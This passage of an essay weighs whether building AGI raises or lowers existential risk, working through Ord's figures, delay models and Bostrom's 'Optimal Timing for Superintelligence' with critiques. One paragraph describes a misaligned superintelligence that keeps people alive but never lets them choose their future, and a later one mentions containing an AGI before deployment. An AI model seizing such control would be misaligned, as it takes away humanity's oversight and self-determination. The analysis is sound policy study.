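|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 7% | 10% | 13% |
| 200 years | 14% | 10% | 16% |
| 300 years | 20% | 10% | 19% |
| 500 years | 30% | 10% | 25% |

Over one century, building AGI raises the total risk whichever assumption we make. If AGI removes all other risk, building it lowers the total over periods longer than about 145 years. If it removes half, the period has to be longer than about 285 years. So two people could agree on every number and still disagree about whether AGI increases or reduces existential risk, because they are considering different periods.

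The table understates the risk of building AGI in at least one respect, because Ord's 1 in 10 already includes the chance that nobody builds a dangerous system this century. If that chance were 50%, the risk from building one would be 20%, and even an AGI that removed all other risk would take about 300 years to offset that risk.

### Objections to the comparison

The risk from AI may not end with the transition to AGI. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne doubt that safe AI would be a stable condition, because researchers will keep making more powerful systems as long as the existing ones are safe. If so, AGI would replace one ongoing risk with another. If the new risk were 7% a century or more, it would be at least as large as the old one, and building AGI would never lower the total risk.

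Other risks might also fall without AGI. On Ord's figures, natural risks are so small that they would take about 100,000 years to add up to the 10% risk from building AGI. The case for accepting that risk to remove others therefore depends almost entirely on dangers that people create and might learn to control through treaties, better vaccines or narrow AI. If the 7% risk from other dangers this century fell by three-quarters in each later century, the cumulative risk without AGI would level off at about 9%, below the 10% from building it.

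People who decide not to build AGI now could still build it later. Suppose they wait 50 years, during which other risks add up to about 3.6%, and safety research cuts the risk from AGI to 5%. The total risk is then 8.4%, lower than the 10% from building immediately, and they still get AGI's long-term protection. A ten-year delay is even easier to justify. It adds about 0.7% of other risk, so it lowers the total risk if it cuts the risk from AGI from 10% to below 9.3%.

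In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Binder weighed the risk of deploying AGI against the risk of waiting. The best time to deploy it is when another year of safety work would remove no more risk than the year of waiting adds. He was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. But even a small risk isn't worth taking today if a short wait would halve it.

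### The case for people alive today

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes a different argument for accepting the risk. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he argues that a superintelligence could cure the diseases and reverse the ageing that kill most of them. He considers only the interests of people who already exist.

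In his simplest model, people today have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence kept their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live for about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately therefore raises their life expectancy if

(1 − risk of everyone dying) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, the highest acceptable risk would be about 33%.

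Bostrom then considers delaying the launch. If the risk falls steadily as safety research advances, the best time to launch depends on how fast it falls and how many people die in the meantime. Suppose research cuts the risk by 10% of its current value each year. Under his formula, it is then best to launch once the risk is below about 19%. That means waiting a little over nine years if the risk starts at 50%, and launching immediately if it starts at 10%.

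The same inputs give a very different answer if the aim is to minimise existential risk. If other existential risks total 7% a century, AGI would remove them, and the risk from AGI starts at 10%, the best policy is to wait about 25 years, until the risk from AGI is below 1%. The total risk is then about 2.5%. The two answers differ because waiting is worse for existing people, who would keep dying of ordinary causes, but those deaths don't threaten humanity's survival.

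So Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* doesn't refute the AGI premise. Someone can accept that AGI greatly increases existential risk and still want it soon, just as a patient can want surgery while accepting that the day of the operation will be their most dangerous of the year. In his preface to the paper's forum version, Bostrom says that he left an analysis aimed at minimising existential risk for future work, and that other factors also affect which timing is best overall. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a commenter who appears to be Bostrom goes further, saying he wouldn't argue that it is correct to consider only existing people.

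Measuring success in years of life also misses some catastrophes. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, and suggests that the tolerable chance of misalignment could therefore be as high as 100% on his assumptions. But if people lived for centuries under a machine that never let them choose their own future, that would be an existential catastrophe by his earlier definition. His model can rate such lives as lower in quality, but it doesn't count the loss of control separately.

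The optimal delay in Bostrom's model also depends on attitudes to risk. He concedes that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it at once. When he gives later years of life less value, the optimal delay is longer. It would also be much longer if people expected effective treatments for ageing without superintelligence, but he doesn't estimate how likely such treatments are.

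In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström finds this kind of argument for speed abhorrent in present circumstances. At 58, he belongs to the group whose interests Bostrom considers, and he worries that AI might kill him before he is 65. An older or sicker person might reasonably prefer an earlier launch, as Bostrom expects.

### Whether delay would work

The calculations assume that somebody can choose when to build AGI. Bostrom warns that real attempts to pause could make things worse. Work might move to less careful developers or into secret military programmes. Better chips and algorithms might accumulate during a pause and cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ended. Enforcing a worldwide ban might require a government powerful enough to become a danger itself, and a temporary pause might become permanent.

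Grossi describes another way a failed ban could backfire. If it cut off research funding but someone built powerful AI anyway, people would understand that AI less well and have older tools for controlling it. He compares this to nuclear power, where accidents led countries to stop building reactors, which may have left them with older, less safe ones.

These are reasons to doubt particular pauses, but they don't show that delay increases the risk in general. Some are also reasons not to rush. For example, developers who can't coordinate a pause may also be unable to coordinate well enough to deploy AGI safely.

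Bostrom advises moving quickly towards AGI and then, in many cases, pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. He expects safety research to advance fastest during the pause, because researchers could study the actual system and use it in their work. A leading company could pause by itself for as long as its lead lasted, but he puts current leads at only a few months. The plan also requires the company to recognise when it has built AGI and to keep the system contained while it decides what to do.
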